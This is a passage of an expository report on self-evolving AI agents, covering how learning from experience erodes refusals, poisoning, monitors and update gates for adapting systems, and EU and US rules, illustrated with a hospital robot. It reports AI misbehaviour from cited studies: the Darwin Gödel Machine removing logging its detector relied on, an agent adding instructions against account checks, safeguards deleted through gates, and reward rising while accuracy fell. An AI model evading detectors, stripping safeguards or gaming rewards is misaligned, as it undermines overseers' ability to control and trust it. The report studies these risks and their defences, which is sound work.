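The best support for the memory results comes from a separate team. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones, on websites and in simulated households. The weights stayed fixed, and the agents used either AWM's stored routines or ReasoningBank's written lessons. (This Zhao is not the one who led Absolute Zero.)

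With AWM, the attack success rate rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three benchmarks. The paper also reports relative increases, which can look more dramatic. For example, a 48.6% increase for DeepSeek-V3.2 on household tasks is a rise from 24.5% to 36.4%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether longer instructions might be the cause. They removed the lessons from the agent's input and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The table gives attack success rates in percent for agents with ReasoningBank; lower is safer. BrowserART contains harmful tasks for web agents, and SafeAgentBench contains dangerous household instructions.

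| Model | BrowserART, before → after | With longer instructions | SafeAgentBench, before → after | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 51.0 | 38.0 | 21.2 → 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 22.0 | 17.0 | 30.1 → 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 64.0 | 49.0 | 24.5 → 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 51.0 | 41.0 | 25.3 → 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 79.0 | 68.0 | 15.6 → 24.5 | 16.0 |

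The extra length had little effect, so the lessons' content must have caused most of the rise. Retrieving more lessons at a time made GPT-4o less safe, even though each lesson was harmless by itself. Attack success rose sharply in the first stages of learning and never returned to its starting level, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a safe response had become unsafe and found that most fitted one of two patterns. Some lessons described an action that is safe only in some settings, such as lighting something in a house. Others gave a general routine, such as opening a container and putting something inside, that works equally well for a harmful purpose.

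In a third group, the lessons only helped the agent write its commands in the right format, so a harmful task that used to fail now succeeded. This group made up between 18% and 39% of the household cases, depending on the model. As with SEAgent and the fake websites, part of the measured decline in safety comes from the agents becoming more competent. They did become more able to cause harm, but the figures overstate how much caution they lost.

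In real use, an agent would also receive harmful requests, so the team added experience from 50 of them. When the agent's memory showed it carrying out these requests, the agent became steadily less safe. When the memory included refusals, attack success rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks. Likewise, the hospital robot could refuse water to a thirsty patient because of a lesson about patients awaiting surgery.

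Together, the two studies are strong evidence that memories of harmless work can weaken refusals in current language-model agents. There is less evidence about tools and workflow, and most of it comes from Shao and colleagues. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes further tests of memory and tools, but it appears to come from the same laboratory. There is even less evidence from physical robots. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists misevolution among the dangers for robots and other agents that act in the physical world, but it relies on the earlier work. The closest test to a hospital ward is Zhao and colleagues' work in simulated households, where the agents could not cause physical harm.

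### Partial repairs

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each component. For the weights, they further trained an Absolute Zero model on 1,000 pairs of responses, using direct preference optimisation to favour the safer one in each pair. For memory, they told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction at the final step to avoid unsafe or harmful answers.

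| What they tried to repair | Measure | At the start | After self-improvement | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, Qwen2.5-7B | Safe rate | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| SE-Agent's memory | Refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent's memory | Attack success | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Hand-written memories, seven models | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| AFlow's workflow | Refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
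| AFlow's workflow | Attack success | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

All the repairs helped, but none restored safety to its starting level. The training recovered about 72% of the lost safe rate, while the warnings recovered only 28% of the lost refusals for memory and 24% for the workflow. The memory warning did not reduce performance, since SE-Agent still fixed 60% of its 50 software faults.

Repairing the weights worked best, but it used labels. The 1,000 pairs came from an existing safety dataset, so someone had to decide which responses were safer. This may be a good trade-off for a hospital, where a robot could learn about corridors without labels while people supply a small number of labelled examples of when to refuse.

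A warning in the workflow is harder to plan, because engineers need to know which step is dangerous. Shao and colleagues found the faulty step by examining the finished workflow, and the next search might produce a different workflow. For tools that an agent writes itself, they recommend scanning each program for known weaknesses and having a model check it again before each new use, but they didn't test this.

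### Bad examples and corrupted data

Misevolution is easy to confuse with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in many other areas. In the best-known case, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers who study emergent misalignment choose the bad examples deliberately, whereas an agent that misevolves may have learned only from its own ordinary work.

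*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* suggests that a small share of bad training examples can make a model less honest. It mixed wrong medical answers into clean training examples, then tested whether models trained on the mixture would contradict their beliefs under pressure. When wrong answers made up 1% of the mixture, dishonesty was about 30 percentage points higher than before the training for Qwen3-235B and 24 points higher for Seed-OSS-36B. Some of that rise could come from the extra training itself, since the comparison is with the untouched models. Reducing the share of bad examples lowered the dishonesty but didn't remove it.

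Another experiment in the same report falls between the two phenomena. Simulated users with biased preferences rated a model's conversations, and the model then trained on the ones they liked. It became more dishonest than a model that learned from normal users. Nobody wrote bad answers for it to copy, but the users' ratings favoured them. Imitating the highly rated conversations did more harm than learning from both good and bad ratings.

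An agent that learns from unlabelled data takes in whatever its surroundings supply, so outsiders who can influence those surroundings can influence the agent. They might leave misleading text on a web page, give dishonest ratings or publish a useful program with harmful code hidden inside. Without labels, the agent has no independent record of what it should have learned, so it can mistake a faked success for a real one.

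Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 versions, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most careful model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.3% of them, and GPT-4o refused one. When the instructions told the agent to assess a project's safety first, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. This is the largest improvement among the remedies, but both models still let through almost a third of the malicious projects. Every project in the test was malicious, so it didn't measure how many harmless projects the agents would reject under the same instructions.

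The hospital robot's safeguards can weaken through more ordinary interactions. If it treats a smile or a thank-you as a sign of success, a visitor can teach it to bring them tablets by being pleasant when it does. A hospital could prevent this by letting the robot learn only from deliveries that staff had ordered, but a hurried nurse who thanks it for skipping a badge check would still teach it to skip the next one.

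## Testing changes when there are no labels

If the robot is rewarded for thank-yous, skipping badge checks can raise its average reward just as a real improvement would. Voting and entropy minimisation have the same weakness, because both make a model more certain whether or not it is right. A measure that training has optimised is therefore no longer independent evidence that the training went well.

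*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a self-published account of the author's own training runs, describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Measuring accuracy requires correct answers, which a hospital doesn't have for most deliveries. The hospital can look for warning signs in the unlabelled data, or it can reserve a small set of labelled cases for testing only.

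### Warning signs in unlabelled data

A simple program can detect a new building or a scratched lens by comparing this week's camera images with last year's, but it can't determine whether the change matters. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model moved to a region where the disease is much more common. The mix of images changes a lot, even though sick patients look the same as before.

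Outputs contain clues too. A count of steps would have exposed the web agent that came to end most of its tasks at the first step. Similarly, if a network suddenly labels 98% of doors "open", it may have collapsed, though it may also be visiting time. (The Model Collapse Step sounds like a warning of this kind, but measuring it takes known answers.)

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 18% of images, their error rates must add up to at least 18%, whatever the correct labels are.

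Agreement between models proves much less than disagreement, because unlabelled data can't expose a confident error that every model shares. For example, two networks trained at one hospital will both treat a yellow wristband as "risk of falling", even at a new hospital where it means "must not drink". The inputs look ordinary, the outputs are as varied as before and the networks agree, so none of these checks reveals the error.

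### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the network's average confidence. If its top answers have an average probability of 0.9 over 1,000 images, the estimate is 900 correct answers. This works only if the network is calibrated, meaning answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Adaptation can easily break calibration. When an entropy update moves the probability of "door open" from 0.7 to 0.9, the estimated accuracy rises by 20 percentage points although the answer hasn't changed.

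Agreement gives an estimate if the models make mistakes independently. For a question with two possible answers and two models with the same error rate e, the expected rate of disagreement is

d = 2e(1 − e)

A disagreement rate of 18% then implies an error rate of 10% (or 90%, if the models could be that inaccurate). Independence is the weak assumption, because models that share training data tend to share mistakes. In the wristband example, both models get every wristband wrong but never disagree, so d and the estimated error are both 0.

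### An alarm for a network that keeps adapting

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, ask less of the network's confidence. It doesn't have to be calibrated, but it should usually be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. They call an answer's doubt 1 minus its top probability, and use 1,000 labelled images from the original setting to choose a threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones as well as possible. For plain classification error, their result is roughly

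error now ≥ (share of doubtful answers now) − (share of answers that were doubtful but right originally)

Suppose 5% of the robot's answers in the old hospital were doubtful but right, and 30% of its answers in the new ward are doubtful. The error rate in the new ward is then at least 25%.

The monitor turns this into a sequential test, which checks the evidence again as each batch arrives:

1. Compute an upper limit U on the original error rate from the labelled images.
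2. After each batch, compute a lower limit L on the average error rate since the start.
3. Raise the alarm if L > U + ε, where ε is the loss of accuracy that the hospital will tolerate.

If the original error rate was 10%, U might be 12%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds once L passes 17%. A margin of 3 points for limited data would lower L from 25% to 22%, which is still high enough to trigger the alarm.

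An ordinary test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will almost certainly raise one if repeated daily on fresh data for a hundred days. To limit this risk, Schirmer and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a limit wide enough to hold at all points in the stream simultaneously. In their experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

With severe noise added to the images, the alarm sounded within 25 steps for every adaptation method tested. It stayed silent on undamaged images and on satellite pictures where the error grew but remained tolerable. It also detected collapse when the team set Tent's learning rate so high that the network put every image in the same class. This is surprising because the monitor relies on the network's own confidence. It probably detects collapse because it reruns the network on the original labelled images after every update and resets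 the threshold. A collapsed network gets nearly all of those images wrong, so the threshold drops until almost every new answer counts as doubtful.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed ones. If a fifth of the new images show yellow wristbands and the network misreads each with 99% confidence, the share of doubtful answers hardly changes and the alarm does not go off. Detection can also be slow, because L concerns the average error rate since the start. If the robot had a 10% error rate for 90 days and then jumped to 40%, the average would take another 28 days to pass 17%.

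The false-alarm guarantee also has a condition. The network must not give low confidence to many more correct answers than before, unless confident mistakes offset the increase. This mostly held in the experiments, but checking it requires labels from the new setting, as Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge. The monitor also missed severe shifts when they paired it with methods that adapt only a network's last layer, until they replaced confidence with a different measure of uncertainty.

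### An update gate

An update gate is a test that a change must pass before the agent may use it, whereas a monitor reacts after the change has taken effect. The gate relies on a probe set, a fixed set of cases with known correct behaviour that engineers keep out of learning. People have to specify the correct behaviour, so an agent that learns without labels still needs some labels for its tests.

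Suppose the robot proposes to add the lesson "Bring water with the morning tablets" to its memory. The gate works like this:

1. Freeze the current version and save all of it, including weights, memory, tools and workflow.
2. Apply the change to a copy.
3. Run both versions on the probe set, which here includes patients who must not drink.
4. Compare them case by case, using a rule that people wrote down beforehand.
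5. Accept the copy if it passes. Otherwise keep the saved version, and record the attempt either way.

The new version brings water to more patients who need it, but it fails because it also leaves a cup beside a fasting patient. A gate that tested only the original complaint, about patients without water, would have approved it.

Real agents propose many changes like this. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports on a gate that replays old cases. Of 383 changes it rejected on this evidence, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made some protected behaviour worse. The real number of conflicts may well be higher, since each round checked at most two protected cases. Performance still declined as approved rules piled up, so engineers also need to test all the rules together from time to time.

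If a fault appears later, operators can roll the software back to a saved version, but they can't undo what has already happened, such as a patient swallowing a drink.

The agent must not be able to edit the gate. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine once removed the logging that its detector of made-up results relied on.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the new version stops correctly in all 300 staged falls in the probe set. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

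p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If a system has no failures in 300 trials with staged falls, its failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The bound applies only to falls like the staged ones. If the 300 trials were really 30 falls, each filmed under ten kinds of lighting, they might provide little more information than 30 trials, and the bound would be nearly 10%.

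A change that makes the robot miss 1% of falls has a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance of passing the gate, or about 5%. If the robot proposes 100 such changes and each is tested on fresh trials, five will pass on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least one will. If the robot also proposes ten useful changes and eight pass, about five of the 13 accepted changes will be harmful, even though the gate stopped 95% of the harmful ones.

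### Why a probe set wears out

These figures apply when each change is tested on fresh cases. If the same set is used every time, the errors no longer average out. For example, if every staged fall is to the right, a change that stops the robot from detecting falls to the left will always pass. The problem is worse if the agent uses the results to choose its next change, because it can then fix the exact cases it failed and nothing else.

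Even without such feedback, reusing the same test set leads to keeping changes that scored higher by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score. Small Qwen models revised their own instructions, and each run used the same 40 mathematics problems throughout. When the models' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of those changes brought no gain on 120 separate problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

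His alternative is a betting game. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and the gate ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. The stake starts at 1. It grows by half when only the new version is right and halves when only the old version is right. The gate accepts the change once the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), but with one loss it takes ten wins. A change that doesn't help has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, however often someone checks the stake.

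When a large improvement was hidden among the proposals, this gate accepted it in every run and accepted nothing else, using about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. When the improvement was smaller, the gate captured a little less of the gain. The 5% limit applies to each change, not to a whole run. The gate also assumes that comparisons don't favour useless changes, which is doubtful if the proposer has already seen results from the same 40 problems.

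Fresh labelled cases would solve this, but ZayxShawn notes that an agent at work rarely gets them. A hospital could instead draw each test at random from a larger pool, tell the robot only whether it passed, and hold back some cases for a yearly audit. The size of the test also matters, as Verma found that a ranking of models based on 36 examples changed when he used 500.

### Keeping the total risk down

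Statistical gates for learning agents predate self-modifying language models. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a minimum performance ρ₋ and a risk δ. The algorithm then guarantees

P(it returns a policy with performance below ρ₋) ≤ δ

Importance sampling estimates how well a new policy would perform by reweighting recordings of earlier ones. If the old policy takes the west lift with probability 0.2 and the new one would take it with probability 0.6, a recorded trip by that lift counts three times. The weights multiply over a long task, so ten such choices give a weight of 59,049, and a few recordings can dominate the estimate. The method therefore tends to need a lot of data.

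The algorithm uses a fifth of the recordings to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. Testing two candidates on the same data and keeping either that passed could double the risk to 2δ. If no candidate passes, the algorithm returns "no solution found". The guarantee assumes that the future resembles the recordings, and it covers only average reward. The hospital robot's reward may measure only time, so a policy could pass with 95% confidence and still bring water to the wrong patients.

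The risk that at least one update makes the agent worse grows with the number of updates. The 2015 paper bounded this risk at 2δ over k rounds, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and so guarantees nothing. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the same kind of gate to a driving policy whose performance is expected to rise with each successive update, but confidence that every update is an improvement is lower than confidence in any single one.

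Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the total by making each attempt stricter than the last. Attempt k gets a risk of

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 0.05, the first three attempts get 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the sum never exceeds 5%, however long the agent runs. Rejected attempts also count toward this total.

A demonstration of the gate used an image classifier and a budget for two attempts. On 25,000 randomly drawn images, the first candidate was right on 3,941 that its predecessor got wrong, and the predecessor was right on 954 that the candidate got wrong, so the gate accepted the candidate. The next candidate scored 0.4 points higher on the development images, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405 on new random draws, so the gate rejected it.

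In 2,000 simulated runs on a numerical task, adopting any change that looked better in a quick test led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. This happened in none of the runs with the gate, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.19%. The gate took 8.9 times as many evaluations and raised final success only from 75.8% to 77.7%. Testing every change at a plain 5% level did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. On a stricter version of the task, even the quick test made no errors. The shrinking budget therefore mainly provides a guarantee over the agent's lifetime, rather than a visible gain.

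Using a stricter significance level for later attempts makes later improvements hard to accept. In one simulated setting, the chance of detecting a modest improvement fell from 29% at the 5% level to under 5% at the level used for the tenth attempt.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) also points out that an accepted change alters the conditions in which the agent is judged. For example, if every robot learns to use the west lift, that lift fills up. The paper's gate corrects for such effects, but the paper does not prove that the combined system is safe.

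### Limiting what may change

A change that removes a safeguard can pass the gate if another safeguard prevents the same failure. Suppose a hospital robot checks the fasting list before delivering water, and the water dispenser also locks for fasting patients. Deleting the robot's check causes no failures on the probe set and makes deliveries faster. If the hospital later replaces the dispenser with one that doesn't lock, the robot can deliver water to fasting patients.

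So and colleagues tested this with software agents that had four overlapping rules against using another person's login. They proposed deleting one rule at a time. A gate that looked for harm in every relevant test case accepted three deletions in a row. The final agent misused logins in 2.5% of runs with the original model, but in 57.5% when a weaker model used the same instructions. (With two stronger models the rate was at most 5%.)

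Larger tests can make a gate more likely to approve deleting a safeguard. In a simulated computer-maintenance task, one safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 points. All six agents stayed safe when the gates used 20 test tasks, but all six lost protection when the gates used 40, because a larger test more reliably detects the real gain from deleting the safeguard. The researchers planted most of the deletions, so these results don't show how often agents would make them unprompted.

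The alternative is to prevent learning from changing some things, as with the feeding robot's fixed constraints. When So and colleagues froze only the rule about asking the owner before deleting anything, all six agents stayed safe, but success on ordinary tasks fell by 5 points. A gate that also tested each version with one safeguard missing kept them safe too, but success fell by 35 points. Freezing also has gaps. In another experiment, the safety rules stayed intact, but one agent added a tip elsewhere in its instructions against "extra profile/account checks".

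Engineers can also tie the limit to the amount of evidence. The method in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) copies the old policy wherever the data contain too few examples:

π(a|x) = π_b(a|x) if N(x, a) < N_min

Here π_b is the old policy and N(x, a) counts how often the recordings show action a in situation x. This protects rare skills, such as stopping for a falling patient, which random probe cases would probably miss. It also preserves rare mistakes, and counting situations is hard when no two camera images are the same. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) combines a test with a cap on how complex the agent's model may become, because a model that can grow without limit can eventually fit any finite set of examples without learning anything general.

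Probe cases and frozen rules both take up staff time. If writing and checking a probe case takes five minutes, 300 cases take 25 hours. Running them in a simulator adds little work, but running them on a real robot with a mannequin, at six minutes per case, adds 30 hours for every proposed change, so the robot could adopt about one change a week. A frozen rule doesn't need its own test for each change, but staff must decide what to freeze and update it themselves when the ward changes. For the hospital robot, it makes sense to freeze the fasting rule, the emergency stop and the gate itself, and to use the testing time for changes to routes and cup positions.

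## Rules and responsibility for machines that keep learning

A hospital that tests every change to a robot still has to know which changes the law allows. Safety approval normally covers a fixed product. The maker submits a design for assessment, and every unit sold afterwards has to match it, but a robot that learns on the ward differs from the assessed version after its first update.

Regulators could require approval for every version. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days, so a maker that submitted one version at a time could release about four a year. That is far too slow for a robot that writes itself a note every morning. Regulators could instead forbid learning in use, which keeps the approved version and the working version identical. But a robot that cannot learn will keep queuing for the full lift, and its tests become less relevant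 as the ward changes.

The remaining option is to approve the procedure and the limits of change in advance. American and European law both tend toward this approach, but they differ in how precisely the maker must describe the changes and in who checks the description.

### Change control plans in the United States

The American version is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress added to medical device law in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A maker submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises them, the maker can later carry out the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The plan has three parts:

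- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

Suppose the hospital robot counts as a medical device and its maker wants to retrain the fall detector every month. The description would name the network and the performance it must keep, such as missing fewer than 0.1% of staged falls. The method would set out which recordings the maker may train on, who labels the test cases, what score a new version needs and how to restore the old one. The impact assessment would cover side effects, such as a detector that works well in one ward's lighting but less well in another's. Under the plan, the maker could not put a version into use if it failed the tests.

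Planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. They can improve measured performance or let the device accept a new input, such as pictures from a different camera. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the types of change the FDA considers suitable were almost the same in the draft and the first final version of the guidance.

The guidance covers both updates that software installs automatically and updates that a person reviews first. The maker should state which kind each change is, and whether all devices will get the same change or each site its own. The guidance therefore doesn't rule out a robot that adapts separately to each ward, but its maker has to show in advance that the automatic tests would catch a bad update on any ward.

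This arrangement suits narrow changes with a measurable result, but it works poorly for a self-modifying agent because nobody can list the tools and lessons the agent will write next year. A maker might get approval for a robot to keep notes about lift queues in a fixed format, but a reviewer would have nothing to test in a plan that lets the robot add any tool it finds useful.

It is hard to find out how many authorised devices learn in use. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices doesn't record whether a device changes itself after sale. Having a change plan doesn't show that a device learns in use either, since the maker can use the plan to release ordinary updates it has developed itself. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency described the devices it had authorised so far as typically locked.

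A robot that only carries water and supplies is probably not a medical device, because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. In that case the FDA would review neither the robot nor its updates, and an American hospital would have to rely on its contract, workplace safety rules and the threat of lawsuits.

### The EU AI Act on learning after sale

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Before such a system is sold, the provider, usually the maker, must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the hospital.

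Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification to a system requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. Article 13 also requires the provider to include these changes in the instructions for the deployer, so a hospital should be able to read how its robot may change.

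The idea is close to the American plan, but the Act requires less detail about method. The provider must document the changes to the system and its performance, but the Act has no equivalent of the FDA's three-part format. For some products, the provider can carry out the assessment itself, so nobody outside the company may have examined the limits.

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Training on majority votes fits this description well. When the robot's model answers 18 cups, adopts 18 as its pseudo-label and trains on it, a biased output becomes an input. The same happens when a robot avoids patients with cluttered tables and so collects fewer recordings of them. The provision fits misevolution less well. An agent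 that practises only on harmless deliveries may stop refusing harmful requests even though none of its outputs was biased, and a provider would have to catch that under the Act's general duty to manage risks.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. It is easy to arrange for people to stop a robot but harder to ensure they understand one that learns, because a nurse who trained with it in January may be supervising rather different behaviour by June. The Act doesn't specify how often staff must be retrained.

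In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed when these rules start and which products they reach, but left the wording of Articles 14, 15 and 43(4) alone. The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. (Article 43 belongs to a part of the Act that has applied since August 2026, but it has little to work on until the high-risk category takes effect.)

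An older product is exempt from these requirements unless its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Once one robot of a given model is lawfully on the market, other units of that model are exempt too. It isn't clear whether a change that a robot learned by itself would count as a design change. If it doesn't, a robot first sold in July 2028 could keep learning for years without having to meet these requirements.

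The Omnibus also moved machinery to a list of products that the AI Act mostly doesn't govern directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Act's technical obligations no longer apply to machinery as such. Articles 14, 15 and 43 would therefore bind the maker of the hospital robot directly only if the robot also fell under another category, such as medical devices that need an outside assessment. If it didn't, the machinery rules would apply instead.

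### Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) covers machines with a drive system and moving parts, such as a delivery robot. Its main requirements become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023). Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies.

Most makers of machinery can assess their own products. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that a third party must assess. One is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". Another is machinery with such systems built in, for which the third party assesses only the learning system.

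The maker can choose among three routes. An independent body can examine a sample of the design, after which the maker ensures that production matches it. The body can instead approve and monitor the maker's whole quality system, or it can check each unit. Examining a sample works poorly if units diverge after delivery. Monitoring the quality system seems to suit learning robots better, because it covers how the maker produces and controls changes.

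Whether a machine needs an outside assessment depends on two terms, "safety function" and "self-evolving behaviour". A safety function carries out a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. Stopping for a falling patient is clearly a safety function, while choosing the quicker lift is not. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those that learned during development and then stayed fixed. The narrower reading fits the ordinary sense of "evolving". Under the broader one, a frozen network that detects falls would also need an outside assessment, as would many other machines.

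The rules most directly relevant to learning are in Annex III of the Regulation. The maker's risk assessment must include hazards from the machine's intended evolution. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if this could lead to a hazardous situation. In effect, the law forbids some learning and permits the rest within limits that the maker set beforehand.

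The Regulation's test for a new assessment is narrow. A substantial modification is one that the manufacturer had not "foreseen or planned" and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require new guards or protective devices that affect the safety control system, or extra measures to maintain the machine's stability or strength. Bolting a heavier arm onto a robot fits this description. If the robot instead learns to pass wheelchairs at 40 cm rather than 60 cm, the risk rises, but the remedy may be to restore the old distance, with no new guard. The change could therefore be unlawful under Annex III without being a substantial modification.

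To fill part of the gap left by the Omnibus, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's provisions on risk management, human oversight, feedback loops and monitoring after sale, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 43(4) isn't among these provisions, so machinery will presumably keep its own test for modifications. For about 18 months after January 2027, makers of self-evolving safety functions will need an outside assessment even though the AI-specific requirements won't yet apply.

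### Which changes the robot could make alone

No authority has ruled on cases like the following, so the table is based on the wording of the rules. It assumes that the maker sells the robot after January 2027. The American column also assumes that the robot is a medical device with an authorised plan.

| Learned change | EU machinery rules | US device rules |
|---|---|---|
| A note that the east lift is full from seven to eight | Alone | Probably alone, as a minor change |
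| Which side of the bed a patient prefers | Alone, within the approved movement space | Alone if the plan covers adaptation to each patient |
| Passing wheelchairs at 40 cm instead of 60 cm | Only if the maker had assessed 40 cm as safe | Only if the plan covers that distance and its tests |
| New weights for detecting falls | Only within limits that an outside body has assessed | Only if the plan covers retraining and the new version passes |
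| Deciding by itself who may drink | New assessment, perhaps as a medical device | New submission, because the intended use changes |

The first two rows contain most of what a hospital would want a robot to learn on the ward. A maker can greatly simplify its legal position by keeping learning out of the safety functions, for example by having a fixed laser scanner stop the motors. The robot would then probably need no third-party assessment under the machinery rules. It would probably not be high-risk either, since AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs such an assessment and the AI is a safety component or the product itself.

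The fasting rule shows the weakness of this approach. A cup of water isn't a machinery hazard in the usual sense, and the maker could describe the software that plans deliveries as a convenience. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for assistance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health is. Software that can send a drink to a patient awaiting surgery is therefore a safety component. It could still fall outside the high-risk category, because nothing in the machinery rules clearly requires a third party to assess it.

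Several limits in the table refer to measured performance, such as missed falls. Checking those limits requires labelled data, so a manufacturer is unlikely to get permission for label-free learning on the ward without a labelled probe set.

### What AI developers commit to

The language model inside such a robot may come from a company that doesn't make robots. The largest developers have published safety policies for their models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that developers typically plan to test for dangerous capabilities during training, before deployment and after it.

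In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how its practices meet Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company will consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

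That commitment covers training after release, but it concerns catastrophic and "systemic" risks, so a model that became slightly worse at noticing fasting patients would not trigger it. Cursor's coding model can get a new version every five hours, so it could go through more than 800 versions between six-monthly reviews. For a product updated that often, the trigger for changed capabilities matters much more than the schedule. An agent that alters its own memory or tools at a customer's site can also change its behaviour without further training by the developer.

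Companies do sometimes pause training for safety reasons. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*. The company made both decisions itself. In September its head of global affairs called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such rules would at least give someone outside the company a say in such decisions.

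A safety case could connect such commitments to a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. For the hospital robot, the maker might claim that it never gives a drink to a fasting patient, and support the claim with test results and the lock on the water dispenser.

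Each update to a learning machine makes its earlier test results less reliable until somebody repeats the tests. A safety case therefore needs to state which evidence expires after an update, and it is stronger if the most serious claims rest on parts that can't learn, such as the lock, which updates don't affect. A safety case like this is also more useful than a general promise to evaluate a model, because the same model may be safe in an office and dangerous beside a patient who can't move away.

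### Who answers for a learned harm

Suppose the robot has learned that thirsty patients welcome water, and it gives a cup to a patient who is about to have an operation. He inhales fluid under the anaesthetic and gets pneumonia. Liability law determines who compensates him. Passing a conformity assessment doesn't settle that question, because the assessment is part of safety regulation, which governs what may go on sale.

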